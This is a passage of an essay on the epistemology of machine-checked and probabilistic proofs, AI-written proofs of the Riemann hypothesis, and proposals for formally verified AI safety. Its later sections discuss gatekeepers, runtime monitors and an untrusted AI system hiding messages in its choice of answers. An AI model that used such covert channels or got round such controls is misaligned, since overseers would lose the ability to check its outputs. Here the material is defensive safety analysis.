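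Easwaran had anticipated this move, objecting that a reader who repeats the test goes through different steps from the author's, so the author has passed on evidence, not a proof. Jackson replies that readers of ordinary proofs also go through different steps. If a proof includes the step that 3/10 is less than 4/13, one reader may cross-multiply and compare 39 with 40, while another works out the decimals. If transferability requires identical steps, proofs with gaps aren't transferable either. And a definition that required readers to be convinced by reflection alone, without random trials, would presuppose that deduction is superior.

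Jackson seems right about readers who are willing to run the test themselves, since they don't have to trust the author. Easwaran's objection still holds for readers who have only the author's record of the test, whereas a written deductive proof would be enough to convince them. It also holds for anyone who has only a reader's report of her own test, because her list of random numbers is no better evidence than the author's.

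In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, Fallis (2013) concedes that he had overlooked the community's goals and that they are critical to understanding how mathematicians choose their methods. He still argues that the goals transferability serves do not explain why mathematicians completely reject probabilistic proofs. Easwaran leaves open whether they should. Natural scientists publish experiments that others can repeat but can't verify just by reading, and Easwaran says that insisting on transferability slightly improves the quality of a body of knowledge but makes it much smaller.

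### Hamami's argument from lotteries

Yacin Hamami offers a reason to reject probabilistic proofs that has nothing to do with passing them on. Someone who holds one ticket in a large, fair lottery can be extremely confident that it will lose, but most philosophers deny that she knows this before the draw. If she knew, it would be hard to explain why she keeps the ticket. Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, applies this to the Miller–Rabin test:

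1. Suppose a person can know that n is prime just because n has passed the test.
2. She also knows that a prime has no witnesses.
3. She can therefore deduce, and so come to know, that any particular number b she hasn't tried is not a witness.
4. But her evidence about b is like a lottery player's evidence about a ticket. She has drawn some numbers at random, none was a witness, and it is very unlikely that b would be one.
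5. People can't know such things from probabilities alone.

So she doesn't know that n is prime, although she knows that it very probably is. Hamami compares her to someone with an urn in which either all the balls are white or more than three quarters are black. After drawing many white balls, that person can be nearly sure that the next ball won't be black, but Hamami thinks most people would hesitate to say that the person knows it.

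Hamami argues that the lottery comparison holds even if n really is prime, in which case there is no winning ticket. He uses an example from the philosopher Keith DeRose, in which a billionaire gives out a million tickets and draws one number from a hundred million. There is only a 1% chance that anybody wins, but a ticket holder still doesn't seem to know that she has lost.

Easwaran had pointed out another difference. A composite number would very probably have failed the Miller–Rabin test, whereas a lottery player would hold the same belief even if her ticket were going to win. Hamami agrees that this makes the test better evidence. But in the rare case where n is composite and the test has missed every witness, the person would still believe that b is not a witness, even if it is one.

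The third premise assumes that deduction passes on knowledge. Schechter's doubts about a similar principle for justification give little reason to reject this assumption here, because they concern very long chains of inference and this one has only a couple of steps.

The argument may also rule out knowledge from ordinary proofs. One of Hamami's explanations of the lottery case is that the player has evidence against her belief, since she knows that some ticket will or may win. Similarly, a user of the Miller–Rabin test knows that it will sometimes classify a composite number as prime. But a reader of journals also knows that referees sometimes approve proofs with fatal errors. If that is enough to prevent knowledge, almost nobody knows the theorems they have read about.

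Another explanation, which Hamami takes from Martin Smith, does separate random tests from checks by referees or proof kernels. A winning lottery ticket and a run of unlucky random numbers are both unlikely, but neither needs a special explanation. If three competent referees miss an error, or a kernel accepts an invalid proof, something has gone wrong that does need explaining. On this view, even a fairly unreliable referee might give a reader knowledge, while a random test with a one-in-a-trillion chance of error could not.

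That would be a poor guide to action, because the random test is far less likely to be wrong. Hamami says his argument is mainly about knowledge, and that a person may still rationally accept a theorem, or justifiably believe it, on the basis of a probabilistic proof. A number theorist deciding whether to rely on a result can therefore accept Hamami's conclusion and still prefer the random test to the referee.

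### What transfers, and to whom

A referee's statement that a proof is correct is not transferable, because it gives the hearer no steps to consider. The proof itself may still be transferable to other experts in the field, and so may an objection that names a faulty step.

An encoded proof of the PCP kind can convince a reader even if she doesn't trust its author, as long as she has the whole string, chooses at random which places to read and trusts the theorem behind the method. The proof meets Jackson's standard of transferability, because the next reader can make new random choices, but not Easwaran's, because the first reader's notes won't convince a second reader who doubts that the first chose the places at random.

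Micali's certificates come closer to Easwaran's standard, because the reader makes no random choices and everyone checks the same file in the same way. As with the fixed public list of test numbers, though, the author can still search privately for a false claim that passes, and the reader has to accept the cryptographers' assumption that such a search is hopeless. If Hamami is right, a reader who sees the certificate pass knows only that the theorem is very probably true.

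A Lean file contains every step, and all readers get the same steps, so there are no random choices to doubt. Easwaran treats computer proofs as borderline, because a reader can check any part but relies on a machine for the whole. By that standard, a proof of a few hundred lines is transferable to someone who reads Lean, and the 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof is transferable to a Lean reader with enough patience to read it all. Nobody can read the original 17 million lines. If transferability requires only that readers need not trust the author, the original is transferable to anyone who can run a checker and understand the formal statement.

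The number theorist's report that con-leche accepted the file on her computer is testimony like the referee's. A colleague who doubts her can run a different checker on the same file.

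## What understanding adds to a verified proof

The number theorist can run con-leche on the Riemann proof and still not know how the proof works. A simpler theorem shows what she is missing. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A program can check this using the identity n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², which means each new odd number takes the total from one square to the next. A person can also picture n rows of n dots and add an L-shaped border of 2n + 1 dots to make the next square.

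The picture helps her catch errors. If a misprint gave the border only 2n dots, she would notice that the corner was missing. It also helps her extend the argument to cubes. The layers that turn each cube of dots into the next contain 7, 19 and 37 dots, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 must equal 4³, or 64. And it explains why the totals are squares. Someone who understood the Riemann proof could hope for the same three benefits: a check for errors that is partly independent of the software, a way to shorten or reuse the argument, and an explanation of why the hypothesis is true.

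### Thurston on what proofs are for

William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) is the classic statement that proofs serve understanding. Thurston, an American geometer, wrote that mathematicians succeed when they enable people to think more clearly about mathematics. He thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem came from people's desire to understand the theorem and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

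Thurston learned from his own career that mathematicians may avoid a field when its theorems spread without understanding. As a young man he quickly proved several major results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but he published the most important ones in a style that few outsiders could follow. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising one another to avoid the field, and Thurston believed that few people still understood what its experts had known at the time. The theorems were still true, but fewer people could build on them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he sent informal notes to about 1,200 people.

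Thurston also thought understanding made mathematics reliable. He wrote that people are poor at checking formal correctness but good at noticing weaknesses in ideas. His example was Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts had come to believe because of its main ideas before anyone could check the details. He was writing in October 1993, when the proof still had a gap that took Wiles a year to repair. The experts' grasp of the ideas had led them to believe, correctly, that the theorem was true, but it had not shown them that the proof was incomplete.

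Thurston's essay was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his work as an example of speculative mathematics. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they warned him against generalising from his own extraordinary ability to what other mathematicians need. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote the essay often forget this context. Thurston did not want a lower standard of proof, and he expected software for formal proofs to become an ordinary tool for mathematicians.

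Jeremy Avigad's *Understanding Proofs* (2008) treats understanding a proof as a set of abilities. Someone who understands a proof can, for example, fill in details for a sceptic, pick out the key steps, see where each assumption is needed and adapt the argument to a related theorem. On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and other people can test it.

### The alien's proof

Some people think a reader doesn't have to believe a theorem until she understands its proof. Quinn Dougherty, a programmer with four years' experience of proof assistants, argues this in the post *Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof*. Dougherty imagines that an alien sends a purported proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a one-gigabyte Coq file, and Coq accepts it. In Dougherty's view, a proof the reader doesn't understand is only evidence, to be weighed like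 any other. A gigabyte of text would exhaust her before she understood it, and she can't fill the gap by asking an AI model for a summary. Dougherty concludes that running the file does not oblige her to believe the hypothesis.

A commenter asked what was supposed to have gone wrong. The commenter thought a hardware fault during the run was extremely unlikely, and said that the reader could take precautions against a virus in the file and should obviously check that it proved the right statement. Dougherty replied that a bug in Coq or a mistake in the formal statement was more likely than a hardware fault, but that the post was about something else. Dougherty had in mind Terence Tao's view that the real skill in mathematics lies in working through a proof and knowing which slips are harmless.

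A friend of Dougherty's suggested dividing a million lines among 1,000 experts, who would each make sense of 1,000 lines. Dougherty guessed that this would give two or three times as much assurance as trusting the software alone. At that rate, Alpöge's original file would need about 17,000 experts, and the shortened one 76. Most of them would be rechecking steps, which a kernel does better. The few experts whose lines contained the theorem's statement and definitions would be the most likely to find something the kernel had missed.

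In November 2026 a file much like the alien's arrived, 1.3 gigabytes in size according to HeadTopics. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in it. It differed from the alien's file in three ways. Its author was a known mathematician whom others could question. Its statement came from Mathlib, where Loeffler and Stoll had described it the year before. And several independent checkers accepted it, including two that have themselves been proved correct.

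Having a known author probably mattered least, because Alpöge had not mastered the parts that Claude worked out, and Claude is closer to Dougherty's alien than to an ordinary colleague. The number and quality of the checkers mattered much more, since a trick that gets past one ordinary checker is unlikely to get past a group that includes one that has been proved correct.

Dougherty's first premise is right, but it gives little reason for doubt here, because evidence can be strong enough to settle a question. The premise also applies to proofs that people understand, since Kempe's readers thought they understood his flawed proof. The alien's file deserves more suspicion than Alpöge's mainly because we know of only one checker in the story and don't know who examined the statement.

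### What mathematicians said

For about a year and a half before the proof, interviewers asked mathematicians how they would feel about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepted and no human could understand. According to HeadTopics' summary of the resulting film, Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that 20 billion tokens of unreadable Lean would not be a proof of the hypothesis for him. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that he does mathematics to understand, and would want to ask the AI how it had solved the problem. Kevin Buzzard found it comical to imagine a billion lines of new functions and numbers defined for no stated reason.

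Others thought certainty alone would be a large gain. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said that if experts had confirmed the statement and several kernels had accepted the proof, it would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first. Researchers could then study it piece by piece. Ken Ono of the University of Virginia pointed to the hundreds or thousands of papers that assume the hypothesis. Buzzard was less troubled by partial understanding than his joke suggests. He told Live Science, in *Proof by intimidation*, that nobody understands the whole of some papers with twenty authors, "and that's fine".

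Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto distinguished proofs that are badly explained from proofs too complex to read in a lifetime. He expected many mathematicians to work through a badly explained one. He said a proof that nobody could ever read would make him more confident of something he already strongly believed, but would hardly change his life as a mathematician.

In Science Friday's *Could AI make mathematicians obsolete*, Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University described an argument for discarding an AI's proof if it is written in ordinary language and humans can't understand it, and asking for a formal proof instead. After the Riemann proof appeared, the Russian site NewsInfo.Ru reported her view that the same proof on paper would have earned almost no confidence.

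Few complaints after 20 November were about whether the hypothesis was true. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* collects several. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about asking why something is true, and that the proof does not explain this at all. James Maynard expected the proof to rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understood it.

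Tao objected that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically", according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. He compared the work to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land barren. In March, according to Understanding AI, he had told an interviewer that mathematicians prize the hypothesis partly because they expect its proof to require new mathematics or a new connection between fields. If so, a proof that nobody can follow establishes the theorem but leaves out much of what made it worth pursuing.

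### Shortening and explaining AI proofs

Mathematicians had already begun to digest an earlier AI proof, released by OpenAI in October, of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The zeros that matter lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026) compares the strip to a road with eight equal lanes. The full hypothesis puts every zero on the centre line, while OpenAI's model proved that the two outer lanes are empty. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* quotes Kontorovich as saying that a human who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal".

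OpenAI's paper was 49 pages long. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that, a few weeks later, Radziwiłł said he had managed to summarise the argument in half a page. He had called OpenAI's papers on the subject horribly written. A half-page summary isn't a full proof, and it is useful only to people who know the field. But a specialist can use it to identify the main idea and examine that idea herself, without having to search for it in 49 pages.

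*Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several examples of other people reusing OpenAI's results. Kontorovich wrote a direct Lean proof of a related result on the zeros, and two other groups formalised improvements to the original bound. Someone who only needs the bound can cite it without knowing why it holds, just as the number theorist can cite the Riemann hypothesis. To improve the bound, a person or a machine needs some understanding of the argument.

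Reworking an AI's proof can lead a mathematician to new results. In August, Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine spent two hours on a paper by Claude about a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, then gave up because he found it too complicated. He has since confirmed Claude's progress on a problem of this kind by a different, more intuitive method and gone further than Claude did, according to Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*.

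The 17-million-line proof, which looked like a much harder case, was long partly by choice. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge deliberately made the Lean code long and was joking when he said a written version would take 250,000 pages. He admitted that the code was full of garbage. Volunteers tried to trim it by deleting everything the final theorem didn't use, but ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that this removed at most about 8% of the code and that the trimmed version never compiled.

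Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic got much further by rewriting the proof with Claude. They expanded the definitions, which turned the proof into one long, flat argument. They then looked for simplifications that the boundaries between files had hidden, and grouped the result under new definitions. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Five days after Alpöge's release, they had a compact version of 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The proof therefore fits Litt's first category, a badly explained proof, better than his second.

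A proof can be shortened without anyone understanding it. Claude wrote all the code and documentation for both versions, and no mathematician had read either in full when they came out. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes a language model that shortens Lean proofs without human supervision, using Lean to check that each new version is valid. The model shortened AI-written proofs by 49% to 87% on three sets of problems.

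Explanations for human readers have taken longer. The second version of Michael Rubinstein's guide to the proof, dated 22 November, had 265 pages, and one central step still rested on 13 claims that the guide did not prove. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that he has since set out the basic argument in 15 steps. One of its main ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. These properties conflict. For example, a nonzero whole number divisible by 2^100 must be at least 2^100. In the proof, the conflict leads to estimates connected with the 1/2 in the Riemann hypothesis.

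Two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, try to follow the whole argument in ordinary mathematical language. AI did much of the writing, and nobody has yet independently reviewed either in full. The company Axiom has announced an extension of the method to more zeta functions. The extension's formal proof assumes three outside theorems, and someone still has to confirm that it states them correctly. The extension is early evidence that people working with AI can reuse the proof before many mathematicians understand it. It also makes Tao's comparison with strip-mining look too pessimistic, though perhaps only for people with access to the best models.

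### Whether understanding should change belief

Of the three benefits, only the check for errors bears directly on whether to believe the theorem, and it matters much less after a good machine check than before one. Suppose that a reader who understands a proof would notice a fatal error 90% of the time. If she starts out 50% confident in the theorem, finding no error raises her confidence to 91%. If machine checks have already made her 99.9% confident, finding no error raises her confidence only to 99.99%.

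That small gain also depends on whether she can catch what the machines missed. All the checkers would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, whereas a reader who knows the subject may notice that a definition behaves strangely. But if she learned the argument from an account that Claude wrote, she may have picked up Claude's mistakes, so her agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Being able to reuse an argument affects how confident we should be in its conclusion only when it leads to new evidence. Lamzouri's different method gives a second reason to accept the result it confirms, because an error in Claude's argument need not appear in his. An extension that only cites the original theorem adds no evidence for it, since the extension's proof would fail if the theorem were false.

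An explanation is even weaker evidence. Kempe's flawed argument seemed to explain why four colours are enough. The proof that replaced it is sound, but Tao says in the HeadTopics interviews that mathematicians still lack a conceptually clear one. The number theorist can therefore call her result a theorem now, and study Rubinstein's 15 steps when she wants to prove something that doesn't already follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

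## Formal proofs that an AI system is safe

Some researchers hope that people will be able to rely on AI systems the way a number theorist can rely on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that she hasn't read. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed that powerful AI systems should have to supply formal proofs that their actions are safe. They argued that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and that checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it is very hard. One checker for the proof language Metamath has only 300 lines of code. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust, just as the groups that checked the Riemann proof didn't have to judge Alpöge's motives.

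The plan builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. A program comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification, and the computer can check the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard for hardware that runs only programs that pass this check. They expect AI systems to write these programs, along with the proofs, as ordinary software rather than neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify easily.

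*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea a more general form with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. The proof may show that harm is impossible, or only that its probability is below some limit. Both plans rely on a gatekeeper, which stops a powerful AI system from taking any action that lacks a proof.

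### From a valid proof to a safe system

Suppose an AI system has written a program to control the heater in a water tank. The specification is that the water stays below 95°C. In the world model, the heater warms the water by at most 3 degrees a minute, the water never warms while the heater is off, and the thermometer is wrong by at most 2 degrees. The program reads the thermometer once a minute. It turns the heater off for the next minute if the reading is 88°C or more, and on otherwise.

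The proof is short. If the reading is below 88, the water is below 90, so it stays below 93 for the next minute. If the reading is 88 or more, the heater is off and the water gets no warmer. Water that starts below 93 degrees therefore stays below 93.

To conclude from such a proof that a real system is safe, one needs four premises:

1. The proof is valid.
2. The world model allows for everything that the system and its surroundings can really do.
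3. Every outcome that people want to prevent violates the specification.
4. The system in use is the one that the proof describes.

Several independent checkers can leave little doubt that the proof is valid, but they can't test the other premises, which can be false even when the proof is valid. If someone drains half the tank, the heater may warm the water by 6 degrees a minute, and the temperature can approach 96. Water at 92 degrees meets the specification but still scalds anyone who touches it. An engineer might also install an older version of the program by mistake.

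The risk that remains has a simple upper limit:

chance of harm ≤ limit in the proof + chance that a premise is false

A proof may limit the chance of harm to one in a million, but only if the world model and the specification are right and the installed system is the one the proof covers. If each of these three assumptions has a 1% chance of being false, the total chance of harm could be as high as about 3%. A better proof or another checker would hardly reduce it.

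### Whether the model describes the world

In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal methods to check part of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Removing every software fault would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

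Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. Tegmark and Omohundro want molecule-designing AI systems to release only molecules that are provably safe for humans. Dickson objected that predicting exactly what a new virus would do requires simulating a human body over a period of years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need data on the body's starting state, and a map of one cubic millimetre of brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson expected AI to help find proofs long before it could help much with building such models.

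Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. The model of the water tank meets this condition while the tank is full, because it gives only an upper limit on the heating rate. For a virus, Ammann suggests modelling whether any of its proteins can get it into a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect anyone, so there is no need to simulate a human body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

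This reply works for infection. But Dickson also mentioned that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. A proof about how viruses enter cells would not rule that out, which shows that a model can be wrong simply because whoever built it didn't think of something.

A more cautious model is less likely to be wrong, but fewer systems can be proved safe with it. If the model of the tank allowed for any heating rate at all, no program that ever turned on the heater could be proved safe. The dispute is largely about whether models can be cautious enough to be true and still precise enough to be useful. A commenter on *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* calls the claim that such models are feasible "risible". Ammann thinks they are feasible where the science is solid and small differences don't quickly grow into large ones, as in managing power grids and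 supply chains.

Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers already work with approximate models whose limits they know. There are about five million bridges, and few collapse. An AI system could design a bridge and prove in Lean that the design follows the engineers' rules. Another participant answered that these rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out.

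Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice probably can't withstand a powerful adversary, so he argued for stronger proofs that would cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries. Such a proof still depends on knowing what those adversaries can do. In the Rowhammer attack, which Omohundro discusses, a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. A proof that assumes that memory stores bits perfectly doesn't rule out this attack.

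He also argued that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any system that really is safe has a proof of its safety. But the theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every situation the axioms allow. A tank with a slow heater may be safe and still have no proof of safety if the model allows for a faster heater. The lack of a proof can therefore mean that the model includes dangers the real system doesn't have.

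Ammann would add a monitor that compares the running system with the model and switches to a simpler, safer controller if they differ. The critic who called the models "risible" likes this idea, but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems too harsh, because the monitor tests an assumption that the proof can't test. In the half-empty tank, it would detect the fast heating while the water was still cool. It would be much less useful against irreversible harm, such as the release of a virus.

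Dickson's last objection was that a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of her is the one described in the proof. It may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it at all. Ammann's answer is to combine the proof with cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware. The buyer would then have to trust the hardware's makers and inspectors, which weakens Dalrymple and colleagues' claim that such proofs require little trust between the parties.

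### Whether the specification captures what people want

Mathematicians have vetted the short statement of the Riemann hypothesis, even though nobody has proved it. Nobody has a comparable statement of "this system harms no one". Anyone writing one would have to decide whether harm includes lost money or privacy, how far into the future to look, and how much of what users do with the system counts. Dickson gives the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context, so a specification that forbids only false statements would miss it, but one that forbids everything that might mislead someone would forbid almost everything.

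Quinn Dougherty makes a similar objection in *Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof*. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but Dougherty thinks more harm comes from differences between the specification and the world. Existing specification languages also can't express many of the things people care about. A property such as non-deception is hard to define precisely enough for a mathematician, and harder to define for a computer.

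Tegmark and Omohundro write that for 15 years the code that prevented an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. They use the case to show how poor security has been, but it also illustrates the problem here. A proof that no missile could launch without the correct code might have been valid and would still have given little protection.

A broad safety claim is hard to specify even when it involves only computers. One participant in the exchange with Dickson, who strongly supports proof-carrying code, pointed out that one can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But proving that its ordinary messages never trigger an unknown fault in a database server somewhere on the internet would require a description of every such server.

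Omohundro's best reply is to prove something narrower. A machine that makes DNA can refuse every sequence that lacks a digital signature from a biosafety board, and erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampers with it. The machine then doesn't have to work out which sequences are dangerous, and the proof needs a model of the machine but not of the human body. People would still rely on the board's testimony that the approved sequences are safe, but if the model of the machine is right, no AI system could make it produce an unapproved sequence.

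Ammann also narrows the proposal, which she doesn't think suits chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do. The narrower proposal is more credible, but it is a large retreat from Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 position that people who want to be sure an AI system never lies should run only versions that provably don't.

Even a narrow specification can allow many answers, and an untrusted AI system can choose one that carries a hidden message. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the system can choose only whether to give it. Most practical problems have more than one acceptable answer, and for those she would limit how much information the choice can carry.

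### The lean-zip test

In April 2026 a programmer tested how much a proof of correctness protects real software. The software was lean-zip, a file compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then told it to look for faults. Claude ran 16 testing programs for about 19 hours. They ran lean-zip on altered files more than 105 million times and found no memory errors in the verified code. Such errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space reserved for it, have caused problems in older compression software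 for decades. The tests did find two faults outside the verified code.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, for which nobody had written any theorems. An archive records how much data it contains, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure. A 156-byte file with a false figure of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made it crash.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. It kept these sizes as 64-bit numbers, which return to 0 after 2^64 − 1. If an archive's stated size was 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum came to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes but let the program read far more data into that space, which can corrupt whatever is stored next to it. Every version of Lean 4 until then had this fault. The proof hadn't ruled it out because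 it assumed that the runtime worked.

The theorem did cover far more inputs than testing could. There are 2^64 different eight-byte files, about 170 billion times the number of test runs, and the theorem covers all of them and every longer file up to a gigabyte. This matters most against attackers, who look for the rare inputs that tests miss.

The theorem is still narrow. A program that returned all data unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything, so lean-zip needs its further proofs about the compression format. The theorem also doesn't cover memory errors. In its report on the code, Claude credited their absence to Lean's type system, which prevents many of them whether or not anyone proves a theorem about the program.

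The runtime is part of the trusted base, and replacing one trusted part usually means trusting another. Amazon uses SampCert, a verified program that adds random noise to data to protect privacy. Lean (2026) notes that SampCert doesn't go through Lean's compiler, so its users don't have to trust it. They have to trust the custom tool that turns the verified code into a running program instead.

### What people have built since 2023

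Dougherty also objected that proofs are slow and expensive, so a company that insists on them will lose to one that gives users what they want. That objection was strong when experts wrote most proofs by hand, but AI has since weakened it, at least for software. Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in the programming language Rust and verifying the new code in Lean. "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," said Son Ho, a member of the team, according to Lean's slides.

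Cryptography suits formal verification because people have already written careful specifications. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes translating a published standard and the Rust code separately into Lean, then proving that they match. Many experts may have examined the standard before anyone wrote the program. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a similar process in which existing libraries supply the cryptographic definitions and AI systems help complete the proofs.

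In November 2026 a team at Google DeepMind announced a much larger proof, for the encryption library of the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematics of the protocol and another 5.3 million to show that the compiled program follows it. The proof is about the instructions the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced them. The agents flagged 1% of the code for people to review.

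The researchers said they spent most of their effort on specifications rather than proofs. The proof covers only the encryption library, so it would still be valid if someone added code to the app that copied messages before encryption.

The largest project directly based on the 2024 proposal has moved towards software as well. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led before Ammann. The original aim was to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that a timely international agreement of this kind had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to tools for modelling and proof, because general models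 were improving faster than expected.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that the agency cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned first to cybersecurity. Its reasons included the open release of high-risk AI models, which it had originally hoped might not happen. A gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a copy of a model that runs without one. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple suggested, as a test case, a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

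Clark Barrett, another author of the 2024 proposal, has co-founded a company called &Truth to verify software with AI. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that the company hopes to do in hours or days what takes experts years. Someone must still write the specifications first, and designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use a program.

In each of these projects, AI helps, or is meant to help, prove something about other software. None of them proves that an AI model itself behaves safely. Researchers can prove limits on the output of small neural networks, but Omohundro agrees that this is unlikely to be practical for the large models behind today's chatbots, which is why he wants gatekeepers.

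### Which safety claims suit a proof

A claim suits formal proof when people can state exactly what must or must never happen, and when whether it does depends on things the designers understand and control. Many properties of software and some properties of physical machines meet both conditions, but general claims about harm meet neither.

| Claim | What the model must describe | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
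| Decompression returns the original data | The program and the software it runs on | Proved for lean-zip |
| An encryption library meets its specification | Processor instructions, memory and system calls | Proved for Signal's library |
| Nobody can log in without valid credentials | The whole computer, including any hardware an attacker can reach | Suitable in parts, harder for the whole computer |
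| A DNA machine makes only approved sequences | Its software, its hardware and possible tampering | Plausible, but depends on the board and the hardware |
| An AI system never deceives its users | The system's behaviour and what people infer from it | No adequate specification yet |
| An AI system harms no one | Everyone and everything it might affect | No adequate specification or model yet |

Proofs of the narrower claims can still reduce the danger from AI systems that nobody fully understands. A verified firewall would be as hard for an AI model to break through as for a person, if the proof covered the attack. But to show that its AI model is safe to release, a company also has to argue from tests and expert judgement.

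## Long safety arguments that people can check only in part

An argument from tests and expert judgement often ends in an estimate of risk, and the estimate holds only if the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't:

risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

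Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The possibility of a flaw contributes one in 100,000 to the total risk (a thousandth of 1%), and the possibility that the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion. The total is therefore about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the reported figure. Refining the report's calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change this total.

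Ord and colleagues consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic.

If a safety argument puts a risk at one in a billion, an unknown flaw in it is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than that it is lower, because almost any other figure would be higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case, in which a physicist spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is far larger than that.

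A second argument lowers the risk if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about one in 90 million.

Ord and colleagues also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. A machine check can remove most of the doubt about the calculations, but it doesn't reduce doubt about the theory or the model.

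### Reviewing a safety case

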